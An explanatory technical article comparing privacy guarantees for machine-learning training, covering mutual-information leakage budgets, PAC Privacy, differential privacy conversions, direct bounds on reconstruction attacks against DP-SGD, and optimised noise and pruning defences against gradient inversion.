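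The error is also an average over all the values, so it can stay high even when an attacker recovers a few of them accurately. Suppose the 300 nats all concern 100 of the 3,072 values. The attacker could then reduce the squared error in those values to 0.25% of its original level, while the average error over the whole photograph fell by only about 3%. Those 100 values might be the part of the photograph that shows a licence plate.

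### How often can a guess succeed?

Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, argue for measuring instead how much the update improves the attacker's chance of guessing correctly. They use the licence plate as their example, where an attacker who wants four digits has to choose among 10,000 combinations and the rest of the picture doesn't matter.

*PAC Privacy* answers it for any goal that an attacker either achieves or doesn't. Let $p_0$ be the best possible chance of success without the update, and $p$ the chance with it. Then

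$$p\ln\frac{p}{p_0}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-p_0}\;\le\; I$$

with $I$ in nats. To see why, suppose the attacker receives an update computed from someone else's data. The chance of success is then at most $p_0$. Mutual information measures how different real pairs of data and updates are from such mismatched pairs. Recording only whether the attack succeeded is a form of processing, so it can't make the difference larger.

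The table gives the highest success rate that the inequality allows.

| Leakage limit in bits | Whether a record was used (50% without the update) | Four digits of a plate (0.01% without the update) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 56% | 0.29% |
| 0.1 | 68% | 1.7% |
| 1 | 100% | 11% |
| 5 | 100% | 45% |
| 13.3 | 100% | 100% |

A limit of 300 nats, or 433 bits, protects neither secret and doesn't fully rule out reconstructing the whole photograph. Elkordy and colleagues estimated the entropy of a CIFAR-10 image at 1,403 bits. If that estimate were right and all possible images were equally likely, a 433-bit limit would still allow perfect reconstruction up to 31% of the time.

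If a computation treats all records alike, a fixed limit on total leakage protects each record more as the number of records grows. *PAC Privacy* gives an example in which each record is equally likely to be any of 100 possibilities and the whole dataset leaks at most 1 nat. If the dataset has only one record, an attacker can identify it at most 36% of the time. For any particular record, that limit falls to 17% with 10 records and 6% with 50.

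A simpler argument improves these figures. Independent records can't leak more in total than the dataset does, so each of 10 records leaks at most 0.1 nats. The inequality then gives 8% for 10 records and 3.6% for 50.

### The same average can hide a rare disaster

A small number of leaked bits does not mean the data are safe, because the number is an average. If all records are equally likely, a protocol that releases a 10,000-bit record in full once in a thousand times and otherwise sends nothing leaks 10 bits on average. A protocol that always releases the same 10 harmless bits of the record, such as the last digits of a few pixel values, also leaks 10 bits. Both protocols meet a 10-bit budget, although the first sometimes exposes the whole record.

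Cuff and Yu analyse the first protocol as an *erasure channel*, which transmits a message with probability $\delta$ and otherwise sends a blank. If there are $N$ possible records, it can leak $\delta\log_2 N$ bits. Applied independently to each of 50,000 records, it would publish about 50 in full.

The inequality from *PAC Privacy* describes this risk almost exactly, because a limit of 10 bits allows an attacker to recover a 10,000-bit record about 0.1% of the time. Lowering the limit to 0.01 bits reduces the chance of full disclosure to one in a million but does not remove it. Nobody can tell from the number of bits which kind of protocol produced it.

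### Which guarantee implies which?

Differential privacy limits what each possible output can reveal, as well as the average. A mechanism $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and any set $A$ of outputs,

$$P[M(D)\in A]\le e^{\varepsilon}P[M(D')\in A]+\delta$$

When $\delta=0$, no output can change the odds between two values of a record by more than a factor of $e^\varepsilon$. This rules out the erasure channel, because it could not have released the same record from any other dataset. But the channel satisfies differential privacy with $\varepsilon=0$ and $\delta=0.001$. Users therefore need a very small $\delta$, and Hayes and colleagues recommend at most one divided by the number of records.

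Cuff and Yu work out the conversions between this definition and MI-DP, which limits the information about one record when the attacker knows all the others. Here $h(\delta)$ is the entropy in nats of an event with probability $\delta$, and $m$ is either the number of possible outputs or one more than the number of possible values of a record, whichever is smaller.

| If a mechanism satisfies | it also satisfies |
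|---|---|
| $\varepsilon$-DP (with $\delta=0$) | MI-DP at $\varepsilon\tanh(\varepsilon/2)$ nats |
| MI-DP at $\kappa$ nats | $(0,\sqrt{2\kappa})$-DP |
| $(0,\delta)$-DP, with $m$ finite | MI-DP at $2h(\delta)+2\delta\ln m$ nats |
| $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-DP | $(0,\delta')$-DP with $\delta'=1-\dfrac{2(1-\delta)}{e^\varepsilon+1}$ |

Pure differential privacy is therefore the strongest of these guarantees, and MI-DP comes next. The first conversion can be loose. The clinic in the earlier example flips a yes-or-no answer with probability ¼, which changes the odds by a factor of 3, so $\varepsilon=\ln 3$. The conversion gives a limit of 0.79 bits, but the clinic never leaks more than 0.19 bits.

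A limit in bits implies a strong differential privacy guarantee only if the limit is extremely small. An MI-DP limit of 0.01 bits guarantees only $\delta=0.12$, and a limit above 1 bit gives no differential privacy guarantee. To ensure $\delta=0.00001$ this way, the limit would have to be about $7\times10^{-11}$ bits.

Cuff and Yu call MI-DP and $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-DP equivalent when the number of possible records or outputs is finite. This means only that a tight enough limit on one ensures any desired limit on the other. For a 24,576-bit photograph, converting a respectable guarantee of $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=0.00001$ gives a leakage limit of about 22,700 bits, which is almost the whole photograph.

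A designer who knows how the noise works can do much better. Tan and colleagues take the standard amount of Gaussian noise for differential privacy, $\sigma^2=2S^2\ln(1.25/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ with clipping length $S$, and substitute it into their leakage limit. After restoring the factor of ½ missing from their proof, the limit for a batch of $B$ examples is

$$I\le\frac{B\,\varepsilon^2}{4\ln(1.25/\delta)}\ \text{nats}$$

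With $\varepsilon=0.5$, $\delta=0.00001$ and $B=64$, this is 0.49 bits for the batch, or 0.0077 bits per example.

Tan and colleagues state the result for $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-DP in general, but it holds only for mechanisms with at least this much Gaussian noise, so it would be wrong for the erasure channel. The $\varepsilon$ must also be for a single step and exclude the reduction that comes from choosing the batch at random. In their experiments, a noise variance of 0.64 gave $\varepsilon=1.7$ for all of training. Putting 1.7 into the formula gives a limit of 4 nats per step, but the noise only guarantees a limit of 50.

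### Bounding the attack directly

Hayes and colleagues directly bound the chance that an attacker succeeds against DP-SGD, without converting from a number of bits. DP-SGD adds noise to the sum of the clipped gradients. Their attacker sees every noisy gradient and knows all the training data except one record.

The derivation compares training with and without the target record. An attacker who saw only gradients computed without the target would succeed with probability at most $\kappa$, the chance of a lucky guess. Including the target shifts the gradients. The bound is the highest probability that an event with probability $\kappa$ before the shift can have after it.

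When every step uses the full dataset, this reduces to a simple formula. A clipped gradient can shift the sum by at most $S$ in each step, so after $T$ steps

$$\text{success}\le\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(\kappa)+\frac{S\sqrt T}{\sigma}\Big)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. With random batches, Hayes and colleagues estimate the bound by simulation. *Bounding data reconstruction attacks with the hypothesis testing interpretation of differential privacy* (2023) derives bounds of this kind that can be calculated directly.

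Over 100 steps with $S=1$ and a noise variance of 100, the target's gradients leak at most half a nat, or 0.72 bits. These settings correspond to an $\varepsilon$ of about 4.4 at $\delta=0.00001$. The table compares the direct bound with the one *PAC Privacy* would give for half a nat.

| Equally likely candidates | Success without the gradients | Direct bound | Bound from 0.72 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
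| 2 | 50% | 84% | 95% |
| 10 | 10% | 39% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.33% | 8.6% |

For the licence plate, the direct bound is 26 times lower. A limit in bits has to allow for protocols like the erasure channel, which usually disclose nothing but occasionally disclose everything. Gaussian noise on clipped gradients doesn't behave this way, so a bound based only on the number of bits is looser than it needs to be.

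Hayes and colleagues also designed an attack to test their bound. It subtracts the known gradients, then chooses the candidate whose gradients align best with the noisy remainder. With ten candidates, its success rate on CIFAR-10 was very close to the bound, so the bound leaves little room for improvement there. The gap between the success rate and the bound widened with more candidates and weaker privacy.

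### Why the advice on batch size seems to conflict

Tan and colleagues recommend small batches for differentially private training (DP-SGD) and large batches when a participant adds a constant amount of noise to the update. The recommendations differ because a larger batch reduces the noise in DP-SGD but does not change constant noise.

The experiment supported both recommendations, but the attack tried to reconstruct the average image in the batch. With DP-SGD, this average becomes clearer as the batch grows, while the limit for each image stays the same. So this result gives a participant worried about single records no reason to prefer small batches.

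Hayes and colleagues found a separate reason to prefer them. They fixed $\varepsilon$ at 4, trained for 100 steps and varied the share of records in each batch, adjusting the noise to match. When each batch held 1% of the records, the bound on reconstruction success with ten candidates was about 20%, and their attack succeeded 15% of the time. At 99%, the bound was 35% and the attack succeeded 32% of the time. Two training runs with the same $\varepsilon$ can therefore differ considerably in how well they resist reconstruction.

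### Does differential privacy demand too much noise?

The best argument for budgets in bits is that reconstruction is often the harm people fear. Everyone may already know who uses a social network, for example, but its users still want to keep their messages and photographs private. Differential privacy with a small $\varepsilon$ hides even whether a record was present, and the noise this requires can ruin a model that much less noise would have protected from reconstruction.

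Hayes and colleagues provide evidence for this. They fine-tuned the last layer of an image classifier on CIFAR-10, and accuracy rose from 62% at $\varepsilon=1$ to 89% at $\varepsilon=10$, compared with 94% without privacy. An attack that searched for the image without a list of candidates began to work well only when $\varepsilon$ was between 1,000 and 10,000, or between 100 and 1,000 on MNIST.

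These thresholds are reassuring only if the attacker knows very little. The direct bound for full-batch training, with $\delta=0.00001$, shows what an attacker with a shortlist might achieve.

| $\varepsilon$ | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Highest success with 10 candidates | With 10,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 16% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 89% | 76% | 4.3% |

Raising $\varepsilon$ to 10 would be a sensible trade-off if the only concern is that an attacker will reconstruct a photograph from scratch, but a poor one if the attacker has already narrowed the possibilities to ten. The table also weakens the case for measuring leakage in bits, since the direct bounds can justify lighter noise without relying on an average.

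Methods described as differentially private can differ in how well they protect data. Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Privacy*, tested two methods against gradient inversion on image classifiers. DP-SGD greatly reduced the leakage but moderately reduced accuracy. PDP-SGD, a variant that relies on an explicit regularisation penalty, preserved accuracy but didn't stop the reconstructions.

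### Putting noise where the data leak

Some parameters reveal more about the data than others. In *Optimal Defenses Against Gradient Reconstruction Attacks*, Chen, Gürsoy and Lei (2024) look for the noise that makes reconstruction hardest for a given amount of harm to training. They use the Bayesian Cramér–Rao bound, which limits how accurate any estimate can be, based on how much the observations change when the data change slightly.

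For a record $x$ with $m$ values, and noise of variance $\sigma_i^2$ on gradient coordinate $g_i$, the bound is

$$\mathbb{E}\|x-\hat x\|^2\ge\frac{m^2}{\sum_i \mathbb{E}\|\nabla_x g_i\|^2/\sigma_i^2+m\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ measures how much the attacker knows about the data in advance. It has to be the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that describes this knowledge. The published proof calls it the smallest, which could make the guaranteed error too high.

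Chen and colleagues measure how much the noise harms training by how much it makes the loss vary after one step, which is $\sum_i g_i^2\sigma_i^2$. If the attacker already knows roughly what the record looks like, the best noise variance $\sigma_i^2$ is proportional to $\|\nabla_x g_i\|/|g_i|$.

Suppose two coordinates of the gradient both equal 1, but the first is four times as sensitive to the data. Equal noise variances of 2.5 total 5 and give a leakage sum of $16/2.5+1/2.5=6.8$. Variances of 4 and 1 have the same total but reduce the leakage sum to 5. With negligible prior knowledge, this raises the minimum reconstruction error by 36%.

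Their printed algorithm squares the sensitivity, unlike the theorem. In this example, squaring would restore the sum to 6.8 and lose the whole benefit.

They apply the same reasoning to *pruning*, which sets some coordinates of the gradient to zero. Pruning should remove the coordinates that leak the most relative to their usefulness, which are those with the largest values of $\|\nabla_x g_i\|^2/g_i^2$. The theorem as published removes those with the smallest values, which would keep the leakiest coordinates.

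In tests on MNIST, optimised pruning of 80% of the gradient resisted an attack about as well as ordinary pruning of 90%, and let the model train faster. Optimised noise also gave a better trade-off between protection and training than DP-SGD did. The results were similar on CIFAR-10, though reconstruction succeeded only at the lowest noise levels.

These results cover only one attack, and pruning may protect less well against stronger ones. The paper that introduced the first practical gradient inversion attack suggested that pruning more than 70% of the gradient would make images unrecognisable. *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2021) warns that this figure came from weaker attacks and may no longer be safe. It also cites findings that adding enough noise to stop reconstruction lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 30%.

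Chen and colleagues acknowledge two further problems with the optimised methods. Their bound isn't tight, and the calculation takes a lot of computing resources. An exact calculation for a 32-by-32-pixel photograph would take about 3,000 times the model's own memory, so they estimate the sensitivities from random directions.

A more serious problem is that the participant calculates the noise from its private gradient, so the amount of noise can itself reveal private information. In the paper's version of DP-SGD, coordinates that reach the clipping limit receive no noise. If one coordinate hits the upper limit for patients with a certain condition and the lower limit for everyone else, an observer can tell exactly who has the condition. Differential privacy would rule out this leak, but the Cramér–Rao bound doesn't capture it because a small change in the record doesn't change a clipped value.

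### Choosing noise from a limit on success

In *PAC Privacy*, the designer first states what counts as a successful attack and how often attacks may succeed, then uses the inequality for guesses to convert this into a budget in bits. The simulations described earlier then determine what noise to add. The designer doesn't need to analyse the computation, which can be a black box.

The Gaussian formula for this noise can give more noise than necessary. For example, if a participant sends +1 or −1 with equal probability, a budget of 1 bit needs no noise, but the formula still gives a variance of ⅓. *Residual-PAC Privacy* (2025) instead sets the uncertainty that must remain after the release, $H(X\mid\text{output})\ge H(X)-\beta$ for a budget of $\beta$. This is the same requirement in a different form, meant to fit the noise more closely to the budget, so it doesn't make the budget any safer.

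The guarantee also depends on the assumed distribution of the data. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients and publishes the average blood pressure of a random half. Most readings are near 120, with a standard deviation of 10, but one patient's is 250. Without noise, the average could reveal exactly which patients were included, leaking up to 1,000 bits.

To limit the leakage to half a nat, the hospital needs noise with a standard deviation of only 0.26, because the average barely changes from one random half to another. Differential privacy at $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=0.00001$ would require a standard deviation of about 1.5 if readings can range from 50 to 250.

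The smaller amount of noise is more than enough for most patients. But including the patient with a reading of 250 raises the average by about 0.26. An attacker who knew which other patients were included could tell with 69% accuracy whether this patient was included too, compared with 53% under differential privacy.
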